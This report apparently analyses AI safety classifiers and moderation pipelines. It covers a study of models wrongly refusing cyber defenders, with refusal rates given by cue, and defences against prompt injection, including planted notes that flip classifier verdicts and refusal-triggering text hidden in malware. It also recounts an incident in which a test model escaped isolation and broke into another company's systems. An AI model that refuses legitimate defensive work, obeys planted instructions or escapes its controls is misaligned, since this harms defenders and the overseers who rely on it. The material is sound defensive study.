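People can also change how a request looks by saying who they are, what they have permission to do, or why they want the answer. A nurse who asks how much of a drug is dangerous may mention the ward where she works. Someone who plans to poison a relative can make the same claim, and a safety classifier receives only the text. Whether the claim should change the classifier's decision depends largely on how often each kind of person makes it.

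### What a claim is worth as evidence

Suppose 1% of requests on some subject are harmful and 40% of honest users mention a professional reason. Of 10,000 requests, 9,900 are harmless, and 3,960 of those include the claim. If 10% of attackers make the same claim, they add 10 harmful requests. The risk among requests with the claim is then 10 in 3,970, or about 0.25%. The result changes as more attackers copy the claim:

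| Attackers who make the claim | Risk with the claim | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 80% | 2% | 0.34% |

The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds of harm start at 1 to 99, and the claim multiplies them by

share of attackers who make the claim / share of honest users who make it.

At 10% the multiplier is 0.25, at 40% it is 1, and at 80% it is 2, so the same sentence can be reassuring, uninformative or a warning sign. It is easy to type, so attackers have a reason to copy it as long as it helps them, and it becomes less reassuring as more of them do. Penalizing the claim wouldn't work for long either, because attackers could leave it out.

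An admission of harmful purpose is much better evidence, because honest users rarely make one. If 5% of attackers state a harmful aim, compared with 1 in 10,000 honest users, an admission multiplies the odds by 500 and raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 1% to about 83%. The lack of an admission means very little, because most attackers know to avoid making one.

Even an informative claim should change the verdict only on some requests. The earlier rule favors blocking when the odds of harm exceed c/C, where c is how bad a wrongful block is and C is how bad a wrongful pass is. When 10% of attackers make the claim, the odds of harm are 1 to 396 with it and 1 to 66 without it, so the claim should change the verdict only if a wrongful pass is between 66 and 396 times as bad as a wrongful block. Below that range the classifier should pass the request with or without the claim,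 and above it the classifier should block the request either way.

A classifier learns how often claims of profession accompany harmful requests from its training data, which may not match live traffic. If red-teamers wrote most of the harmful examples and often posed as professionals, the classifier could learn to treat a claim of profession as a warning sign, even on a service where honest users make most such claims.

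### Refusals in a cyber-defense competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests this may have happened. It examines 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders in an approved event, so the study counts every refusal as a wrongful block. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

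The researchers compared prompts with and without two cues: security vocabulary (a list of 11 words such as "exploit" and "payload") and a statement of authorization, such as a mention of the competition or of being on the defending team.

| Cue | Refused with the cue | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Security vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Statement of authorization | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Statement of authorization, in prompts with security vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

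Prompts with security vocabulary were refused 2.72 times as often as those without it. Prompts that said the work was authorized were also refused more often. When the researchers removed that statement from refused prompts, the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

The models' refusal rates were also highest for some of the most important defensive work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% of those about analyzing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, but none about analyzing logs.

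The paper offers two explanations for the effect of authorization. A justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or models may have learned that attackers often claim to have permission. Either would be a particular problem for automated security agents, because their standing instructions usually describe their role and they can't easily rephrase a refused request.

The study found that a prompt's general meaning predicted refusals much better than keywords did. It compared meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Refused prompts also clustered together by this measure. Of the ten nearest neighbors of a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for the other prompts. The paper concludes that the models respond to a prompt's similarity to harmful content rather than to particular words.

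The keyword predictions used only the vocabulary and authorization labels, and had a low AUROC of 0.572. This is weaker evidence against a keyword effect than it seems, because both cues were rare. The published rates imply that about 118 prompts contained security vocabulary and about 133 contained a statement of authorization. About 90% of the prompts had neither, so the labels couldn't rank those prompts against each other. Even if the cues caused the full differences in the table, they would give an AUROC of only about 0.56. The models could therefore have reacted strongly to these cues and also to the general subject.

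### Did the claims cause the refusals?

The students chose when to mention authorization. They may have done so mainly when a request sounded like an attack, in which case those prompts would have met more refusals anyway. The vocabulary comparison has the same weakness, because the neutral prompts were different requests, not matched to the others, although the paper calls them "semantically equivalent".

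Removing the statement from the same prompts should have helped to settle this, but the researchers rewrote only the prompts that the models had refused. The models had refused about 29 of the 133 prompts, and they answered about 11 of those after the change. The researchers didn't retest the prompts that the models had answered the first time, so the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall. The models might have answered some of the 11 if the researchers had resent the original text. For a fairer test, the researchers could rewrite all 133 prompts and also resend the originals to measure how often the models' decisions change when the text doesn't.

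The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both cues is also very uncertain. It apparently comes from 5 refusals in 10 prompts. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%, which includes the 28.7% rate for prompts with security vocabulary alone.

The labels add more uncertainty because software assigned them by searching for set phrases. It counted the word "defender" as a sign of authorization, and the paper mentions no exception for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows. It also counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, though a helpful analysis of malware could easily contain those words, so the refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high.

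Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The software had labeled 50% of them refusals, the researchers labeled 35%, and their labels matched the software's on 80%. The paper therefore describes its refusal rates as upper bounds. But the software labeled only 12.2% of all responses refusals, so labeled refusals must have been far more common in the sample than in the whole collection. The figures imply that about 35 of the 100 labeled refusals were wrong and that the software missed about 5 real refusals among the other 100. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the errors nearly cancel out, and the true refusal rate is still about 12%. Differences between groups are less certain, since wrong labels may be more common in some groups.

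The study is good evidence that these models often refused honest defenders and that a statement of authorization didn't reliably help. It is weaker evidence that the statement itself increased refusals. All three models are now old, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still met high refusal rates across leading models in August 2026.

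Real attackers have obtained help from AI models by claiming to own the systems involved or to be testing security, according to 2026 reports by Cisco Talos and by the security company Sophos, as described in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*. The reports cover attackers who got at least some help, so they don't show how often such claims fail. They do show that a model that refuses an honest student isn't necessarily hard for a criminal to persuade.

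### Judging the content instead of the claim

One remedy is to ignore what users say about themselves. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five properties:

| Property | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to nearly all |
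| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | Non-expert to expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency | How often honest users make such requests | Almost never to routinely |

The first three properties help to estimate C in the cost calculation, and defensive benefit helps to estimate c. Expected frequency is weak evidence about the probability of harm, because a request that defenders almost never make is more suspicious. An attacker can't change any of these ratings by adding a sentence about their job.

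The framework can also separate requests that a topical classifier would treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests about making software start automatically, one for Windows and one for a type of network device. Three standard classifications of cyberattacks put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request less risky and less complex, and considered it much more common among honest users.

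Each developer would still have to decide which ratings to accept. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies passes a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would block a request to review a website's address settings and suggest security improvements, because the experts rated the risk as medium, but the two looser policies would allow it. Only the loosest would allow a request to stop a network monitor from raising alerts about traffic from certain addresses. Such a request could be routine maintenance or a way to hide a theft.

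Ignoring all statements of purpose also means ignoring admissions of malicious intent, which are evidence. Linder and colleagues describe a request to collect files likely to contain passwords and then delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when its introduction was openly malicious and complied when it had no such introduction. The paper treats this as an inconsistency caused by irrelevant wording, but refusing someone who has announced a malicious purpose is reasonable. The more worrying result is that all three models complied when the malicious introduction was absent.

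The most serious objection to the framework is that an attacker can split a harmful task into small requests that each get a low rating. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They conclude that developers also need checks that cover many requests at once.

It is also unclear how well the ratings would work in an automatic system. Experts disagreed about some of them, such as the skill needed to extract data from a particular Windows file, and the paper describes the expected-frequency ratings as highly subjective. The paper doesn't build or test a classifier that assigns the ratings, so the error rates of such a classifier are unknown. A classifier trained on the experts' ratings could also learn to use vocabulary as a shortcut.

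Even if every request were rated perfectly, an authorized tester and a thief would get the same verdict on the same request. If the work is valuable but dangerous, a developer who can't tell them apart has to allow it for both or block it for both.

### Verifying the person

AI companies now offer programs that loosen safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. A verified account is much harder to copy than a sentence. Suppose 20% of honest users get a verified account and only 0.5% of attackers do. If 1% of all requests are harmful, as before, the risk that a verified user's request is harmful would be about 0.025%, a tenth of the lowest risk in the earlier example. The risk for everyone else would rise slightly, to 1.24%.

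Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed terms:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorized attacks to test security, exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorized high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
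| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Organizations that want Red Team Access must provide evidence of their security work and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand.

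Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious intent in every tier, even for approved users. It warns that approved users may still run into refusals on permitted work. It also retains their data by default to watch for misuse, which could be a problem for a security team that handles confidential material.

OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. Approved users must also switch on the reduced refusals, and some safeguards remain. On OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Daybreak Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place, so only the Red tier reduces refusals. Individuals can't normally apply for Red. Blue also makes no difference on the earlier GPT-6 Astra unless the user belongs to an organization approved for Red. This may explain why turning on Daybreak Blue didn't help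 the researcher veritas after Astra refused to unscramble a fingerprinting script.

Google has a similar program, Fairwind. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited to governments and trusted partners. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google offered its new model to this group first.

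The choice of tier can matter enormously. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that each setup completed in an internal test:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

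OpenAI says Daybreak Blue removed the separate safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the remaining refusals must therefore have come from the model itself, and OpenAI had to train a different model to avoid them. The test covered only high-risk work such as developing exploits, so Daybreak Blue may help much more with ordinary defensive work.

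### What verification can't establish

These programs check a user's identity and profession more thoroughly than their permission or purpose. For Red Team Access, for example, Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. This confirmation is still a claim, although a named organization has more to lose by lying than an anonymous user does. An employee can also misuse an approved account, or someone can steal it. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal. But OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

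A mistake can also do more harm than it would on an ordinary account, because the attacker gets a more permissive model. In the verified-account example, the odds of harm are 1 to 3,960, so blocking a request would still be better than passing it if a wrongful pass were more than 3,960 times as bad as a wrongful block.

Verification can wrongly exclude people too. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes being turned down after passing the identity check, although Anthropic had approved them immediately. A support employee replied that OpenAI's process allowed no retries or appeals, though support later agreed to keep looking into the case. The researcher suspected a software bug. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but wrongly failing the check affects every later request that person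 makes.

Verification may not protect an analyst from text that triggers refusals. Anthropic's program loosens only its cybersecurity safeguards, so those for biology stay in place. If a malware author added text about biological weapons to a file, the biology classifier could still block an approved analyst doing work that Defense Access permits.

### The dispute over who sets the limits

Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* argues that security teams should set their own limits instead of applying for exceptions to an AI company's rules. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Talos points out that most organizations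 couldn't have switched so easily.

Talos suggests four ways for a team to get this control:

| Approach | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Run a model on its own hardware | High cost and a need for specialist staff |
| Rent hardware to run a model of its choice | Scarce capacity, and shared services may add their own filters |
| Automatically send refused requests to a less restricted model | The two models may interpret the same request differently |
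| Share a model with other organizations in the same industry | Members must agree on rules, and may all need it at once |

The third approach passes refused tasks to a more permissive model, the reverse of Anthropic's fallback, which sends flagged requests to a weaker one. This would do little harm when the refusals are mistakes, but it would also override correct refusals. For example, if an outsider's planted instructions had taken control of a security agent, the commercial model might refuse to carry out the attack, and the system would then pass the task to the more permissive model.

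In a later newsletter, Cisco Talos says the controls should be in the software that runs a team's agents, where the team can restrict what the agents do. A model could then read and explain any malware without being able to delete files or contact outside systems. This approach would remove many wrongful blocks, but its safety would depend on each team setting the restrictions correctly. Malware could also still mislead the model with a false statement that a file is harmless.

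Talos argues, in part, that restrictions mainly burden defenders, since attackers can choose open models that rarely refuse. But according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers whose records Talos studied had used mostly closed models. Those models' safeguards evidently didn't stop them, but the hackers' choice suggests that open models aren't yet a full substitute. Better safeguards on closed models could therefore still make attacks harder.

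OpenAI draws a very different lesson from the Hugging Face incident. During the test, its models were running with reduced safeguards and got past the controls meant to isolate them, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites this as a reason for governments to set safety and security requirements for organizations that develop, host or deploy models. These rules could apply to the hosting services that Talos recommends as a way around AI companies' filters. OpenAI has a commercial interest in them because some of those services run open models that compete with its own.

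The incident supports both concerns. The refusal delayed a victim's investigation, and the break-in showed that a capable model with fewer safeguards can cause harm even when its operator has no malicious purpose. Checking the operator's identity would not have prevented the refusal or the break-in.

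## Designing a moderation pipeline that limits both errors

Classifiers will keep making both kinds of error, even on requests from verified users. The pipeline around a classifier largely determines how much harm each error does and what happens when the classifier returns no usable verdict.

### When there is no verdict

A verdict can be missing because a model refused, took too long, or wrote something that the software can't read as "safe" or "unsafe". This happens even without an attacker. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard-model setups on harmful and harmless texts surrounded by Wikipedia passages. At 32,768 words, WildGuard's output was unreadable for 39.7% of the inputs.

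Some widely used software lets content through when a safety check doesn't run or finish. According to Microsoft, if the content filter on its Azure AI service is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the developer's code has to look for an error message in the response. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails software says that a check that fails to run counts as not triggered by default, though developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead. Conventional security products often do the opposite. Sophos' *Web* guidance, for instance, recommends blocking any file the scanner can't fully read.

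Neither policy is safe against someone who can cause a missing verdict on purpose:

| Response to a missing verdict | What an attacker gains by causing one |
|---|---|
| Let the content through | Malicious content goes unexamined |
| Stop the content | Other people lose access to harmless content |
| Record "no verdict" and escalate | Delay, and extra work for reviewers |

The third policy limits both errors, and security companies recommended it after attackers planted refusal-triggering text in software packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* advises escalating any file that a model refuses to analyze and never clearing it. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, suggests sending such a file to a conventional scanner, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the file can run safely) or a person.

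When one model refuses to assess a file, another often can. Cohen gave one of the malicious files to several models. Claude refused in every setup, and Gemini refused through its API but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the file to the end and identified both the planted text and the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had sometimes begun to describe the malware correctly before a separate safety layer deleted its answer.

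The pipeline also has to hold content while a second check runs. Zscaler recommends a delay before anyone can install a newly released package, which causes little trouble because few developers need a package on the day it comes out. Someone chatting with an assistant won't wait hours for a reviewer, so a chat service needs a second check that is automatic and fast.

### How much a review queue can handle

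Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day and its model refuses 0.5% of them. If people spend 15 minutes reviewing each of the 50 refused files, the reviews take 12.5 hours of work a day.

An attacker can easily overload human reviewers by submitting files with refusal-triggering text. An extra 1,000 files would raise that day's total from 50 to 1,050. A team that can review 60 files a day has room for only 10 beyond its normal load, so it would need 100 days to clear the backlog. ESET warns that attackers could exploit this delay by steering AI agents toward actions that require human review.

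An automatic second check that settled 90% of the refused files would leave people with 5 to read on a normal day and 105 on the day of the attack. The company could also group files that contain the same planted text and limit how many files one sender can have in the queue, though an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit. The company shouldn't automatically clear or block files that don't fit in the queue, because an attacker could then flood the queue to get that result.

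Sending low-confidence verdicts to review catches fewer attacks than one might expect. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models sort news articles by topic after planting notes that stated a false topic. Verdicts changed by the notes usually had lower confidence than normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But when the researchers set the threshold to send about 5% of ordinary articles to review, 36% to 73% of the changed verdicts from three language models still went unreviewed. When the notes also included a claim of certainty, 95% to 100% did. Yao and colleagues also cite a study of guard models by Azizi and colleagues, in which reviewing 10% of traffic, chosen by low confidence, reduced the share of attacks that got through only from 60% to 54%.

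### Marking untrusted text as data

A pipeline can tell the model which text comes from an outsider and instruct it to analyze that text without obeying it. In Yao and colleagues' tests without any defense, the note that claimed certainty changed almost every verdict from the three language models. With a brief warning not to follow instructions in the article, the note still changed 99% to 100% of verdicts. Putting the article between markers, with explicit rules in the system message (the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions), lowered the rate to between 1% and 3%.

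The same rules were much less effective when they came after the question. On GPT-6 Luna, the only model on which the researchers compared positions, the note still changed 33% of verdicts. Planted text that imitated the closing marker changed 89%, compared with 3% to 4% when the rules were in the system message.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) found a smaller benefit from markers in AI agents. They reduced attack success rates from 26% to 23% on one model, 22% to 13% on another and 30% to 25% on a third. Yao and colleagues didn't test markers and rules separately, so the rules may account for most of the benefit in their study.

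A separate attack detector did better in the agent tests, lowering the attack success rate to between 4% and 6%. But with the detector running, Qwen3-32B completed only 37% of its tasks when there was no attack, down from 84%. A developer who looked only at the attack results would choose the detector without seeing this drop.

Marking text as data also does little against false statements. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defenses look for instructions, so a false claim that the model is meant to believe can get past them. But such claims don't always work. In one test the paper cites, comments falsely stating that code had passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

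Refusal-triggering text is a harder problem, because a separate safety classifier can still react to it. Cohen recommends marking files as data but also notes that the safety layer evaluates the entire input, no matter where the alarming text appears. To prevent these refusals, the classifier would have to use the markers, and its training data would need to include harmless requests to analyze alarming documents. Some classifiers already depend on markers for another purpose, such as Microsoft's detector for indirect prompt injection, which works only if the developer marks the documents in the prompt.

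### Judging an input in parts

Long inputs make harmful passages easier to miss. Chen and colleagues placed short texts inside neutral passages and measured how recall changed with the total length:

| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Unreadable outputs at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 87.9% | 33.5% | 0% |
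| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 6.5% |

Across all 15 setups, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points, mainly because harmful text made up a small share of the input, not because the input was long. When the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, average recall fell only from 85% to 68%. They counted unreadable outputs as wrong verdicts, so a pipeline could have escalated some of WildGuard's misses.

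The simplest remedy is to split the input into pieces, judge each piece separately and flag the input if any piece is unsafe. Chen and colleagues set the size of the pieces by the length of the input. Their method raised the main scores of six guards by about 22 percentage points on average over five test collections, though two guards that already handled long inputs well gained almost nothing. The method also requires more computation.

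Splitting can limit wrongful blocks too, as in the housing charity example, because the system can discard a flagged piece and process the rest. Similarly, when OpenAI's Guardrails software is used with agents, it blocks only the flagged action or result by default, and the agent continues and explains the problem to the user.

But flagging the whole input whenever one piece looks unsafe can cause many more false alarms. If each of k harmless pieces has an independent chance f of being flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is

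1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

A 32,768-word document splits into 64 pieces of 512 words. With a false positive rate of 1% per piece, about 47% of harmless documents would be flagged. To keep the rate for whole documents at 1%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.016% per piece. Errors on pieces of the same document are usually somewhat correlated, so the real increase would be smaller.

A piece can also be misleading out of context. A quotation from a hateful speech may look like hate speech without the paragraph that condemns it, and a harmful request spread over several pieces may look harmless in each one. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses overlapping pieces, which keeps a short passage from being cut in two but doesn't bring together fragments that are far apart. Cunningham and colleagues found that red-teamers had used such fragments to get past an input classifier. A system that judges pieces therefore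 still needs some check of the whole text.

### Explanations, fallback and conventional scanners

Telling users which part of a request caused a block lets them fix it. When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the developer gets a content filter error, and Microsoft suggests changing the prompt and trying again. That helps little if one of twenty attached documents caused the block. When planted text on Wikipedia stopped the agent, finding the cause took twelve hours. Naming the page in the error might have reduced that to minutes.

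An explanation can also show an attacker what to change. A service can reduce this risk by naming the flagged document or message instead of the exact words, and by giving less detail to accounts with many flags. *Defensive Refusal Bias* notes that automated agents can't easily rephrase or retry a refused request. Explanations therefore help these agents less, but their developers could program them to remove a flagged document and continue.

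Falling back to a second model can help a scanner as well as a chat service by supplying a missing verdict, but the same planted text may also mislead the second model. In Yao and colleagues' study, when the strongest planted note changed one language model's verdict, a second language model gave the same wrong answer 99% to 100% of the time. Jev 1.14, a model built only to choose among options, did so 10% to 12% of the time.

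Using Jev as a second opinion and sending disagreements to review would have let through only about 12% of the changed verdicts from two of the language models. This method didn't suit the third, GPT-6 Luna, because Luna and Jev disagreed on 6% of ordinary articles, more than the 5% the researchers were willing to review.

Text about weapons can't make conventional scanners refuse, because they don't interpret language. In Cohen's example, several warning signs could be detected without an AI model. The package supposedly contained only descriptions of data types, yet it ran disguised code during installation.

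Attackers have long disguised code to get past the fixed rules of conventional scanners, and language models are often better at working out what disguised code does. These scanners also can't do much for a chatbot, because a typed question has no code to examine or run.

### Appeals and flag-rate alerts

Some wrongful blocks need a person to correct them. In a post on Microsoft's forum, Müller (2025) reported that the filter was blocking legitimate transcripts that mentioned self-harm from a service that transcribes therapy sessions for licensed clinicians. Microsoft's support staff said they had forwarded a request for an exception, but Müller saw no change. This is only one complaint, but it shows why appealing individual verdicts isn't always enough. Therapy sessions often include discussion of self-harm, so the service needed a different rule for all its transcripts. Microsoft lets approved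 customers turn off its filters or have them label content without blocking it, but turning them off removes the protection as well as the errors.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a broader use of corrections, in which developers or security analysts periodically review misclassified requests, then expand the list of allowed uses or add new attacks to a blocklist. A person approves the changes, which makes it harder for an attacker to alter the rules by submitting many similar requests.

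Appeals reveal wrongful blocks but almost never wrongful passes, because someone who gets harmful help has no reason to complain. A developer who adjusted a classifier only in response to appeals would tend to make it more lenient. Checking a random sample of passed requests would correct for this, but it takes a lot of review. In the earlier example of a million requests, a classifier with 90% recall missed 100 of the 1,000 harmful ones and passed about 989,000 requests in all. A reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 of these, on average, to find one miss.

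Sudden changes in the flag rate can reveal problems sooner. If a scanner normally refuses 50 of 10,000 files a day, the daily count would usually vary by chance between about 36 and 64. An alert at 75 would rarely go off by accident and would immediately catch an attack that added 1,000 refusals. The alert would probably miss an attack that blocked 20 requests a day from one customer. A company could catch that smaller attack by tracking the rate for each customer, template and source document.

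A sudden drop should also trigger an alert, because it may mean a classifier has stopped working. But an alert doesn't identify the cause. A news event can change what people ask about, and a software update can change a classifier's scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes that stayed the same while the model they read changed. A check based on estimated flag rates missed its goal of detecting 90% of the cases in which the update had damaged the probe.

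Resetting the threshold automatically would be risky. Suppose a system always adjusts it so that 1% of recent traffic gets flagged, and an attacker adds m items with very high scores to 1,000 ordinary ones. The attacker's items take up the whole 1% when

m = 0.01 × (1,000 + m),

which gives m ≈ 10.1. About ten planted items per 1,000 could therefore push the threshold above the score of every ordinary item. Any harmful request with a lower score than the planted items would then pass, so someone should investigate an alert before changing the threshold.

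### A cheap first check and a stronger second one

Few companies can afford to run their best classifier on everything. If a first check costs c₁ per request, a second costs c₂, and a share e of requests reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

If the first check costs 1% as much as the second and escalates 5% of requests, the pipeline costs 6% as much as running the second check on every request.

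Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that protect Claude models from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per million queries.

| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Vulnerabilities per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
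| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The last system costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Part of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software, and most of the rest comes from the probe, which costs almost nothing to run.

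How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. The paper compares the last system's refusal rate of 0.050% with 0.38% for an earlier published version. Compared with the old system in the table, which refused 0.073%, refusals fell by about a third. The last system refused more traffic than either intermediate system. None of these rates separates correct refusals from mistaken ones.

The evidence that the last system is the hardest to break is weak. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the old system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for judging an answer together with its request is stronger. All three newer systems do this, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. However, the red-teaming questions and rewards changed between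 tests, and experts outside the reward program found ways to break the third system consistently, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Coded language can fool a classifier that sees only the answer, but it also makes the model less useful to the attacker. One attack of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

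A two-stage system can't recover what the first check misses. If the first check catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches about 88%. It could miss many more mildly worded requests if the first check relies on subject or alarming words. Averaging scores helps with the opposite error, blocking harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would be less likely to trigger it.

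A classifier that reads the request also reads any false claim of permission or purpose in it, so the extra context can mislead the classifier as well as help it.

### Checking what an agent changed

When an AI agent acts on a computer, a judge can avoid misleading descriptions by examining the results. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared two judges that used the same language model and definition of harm. The text judge read the agent's instructions, its recorded actions and its final message. The state judge could inspect only the files, settings and other data the agent left behind.

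For example, an agent might email a presentation to the group its user named. The record looks routine, but the group includes an outsider. A judge that checks the membership list can discover the leak.

The two judges often missed different harms. Of 127 harmful episodes on which both gave a verdict, both caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the text judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. Flagging every episode that either judge flagged would catch 86%, compared with 60% for the text judge alone and 78% for the state judge alone.

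Framing seems to explain many of the text judge's misses. On two of the three test collections, it missed 31 harms, and in 27 of those cases its explanation mentioned authorization, instructions or routine work. That count somewhat overstates the effect of framing, because the explanations mentioned an authorized environment about as often when the judge caught a harm (54%) as when it missed one (55%). The other two reasons are stronger evidence, because the explanations described the agent as following instructions in 52% of misses and the action as routine in 35%, but gave either reason in at most one of the 35 correct detections.

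Setia and colleagues also varied the framing while keeping the agent's harmful action and its result the same. The text judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs without a statement of authorization and in 1 of 6 with one. With so few runs, this difference could easily be due to chance. The state judge caught the harm in all 6 runs at every level of framing, as expected, because it was not given the text.

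The state judge can also miss harm when an agent obeys a harmful instruction but leaves nothing changed, or when the damage happens after the check. In one case, it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot taken before the agent started would have shown the difference. The judge also returned no verdict on 26 of 75 browser episodes, which the researchers correctly did not count as harmless.

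Two separate judges worked better than one judge given both kinds of evidence. On 150 episodes, the separate judges caught 77% of the harms, while the combined judge caught 69%. The combined judge apparently accepted the agent's written account instead of investigating further. It used its tools an average of 12.6 times, compared with 24.1 for the state judge, which could not read the agent's record.

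Letting either judge flag an episode caught more harmful episodes, but it also raised false alarms from 6 to 15 of 86 harmless episodes, or from 7% to 17%. The researchers estimated that this setup costs about 1.7 times as much as the single judge with both kinds of evidence. If one episode in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct at the 17% false-alarm rate.

Sending people only the episodes on which the judges disagree would reduce errors, but it would require a lot of human review. On the collection with human labels, the judges were wrong on about 15% of the episodes where they agreed, compared with 20% if the system accepted every verdict. About 16% of episodes would need review, which is 1,600 a day for a service that handles 10,000.

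Setia and colleagues therefore don't recommend the state judge for live monitoring. They suggest running it once on a large set of test tasks to find harms that existing checks miss, then writing simple, fixed checks that catch those harms and take little compute to run every time.
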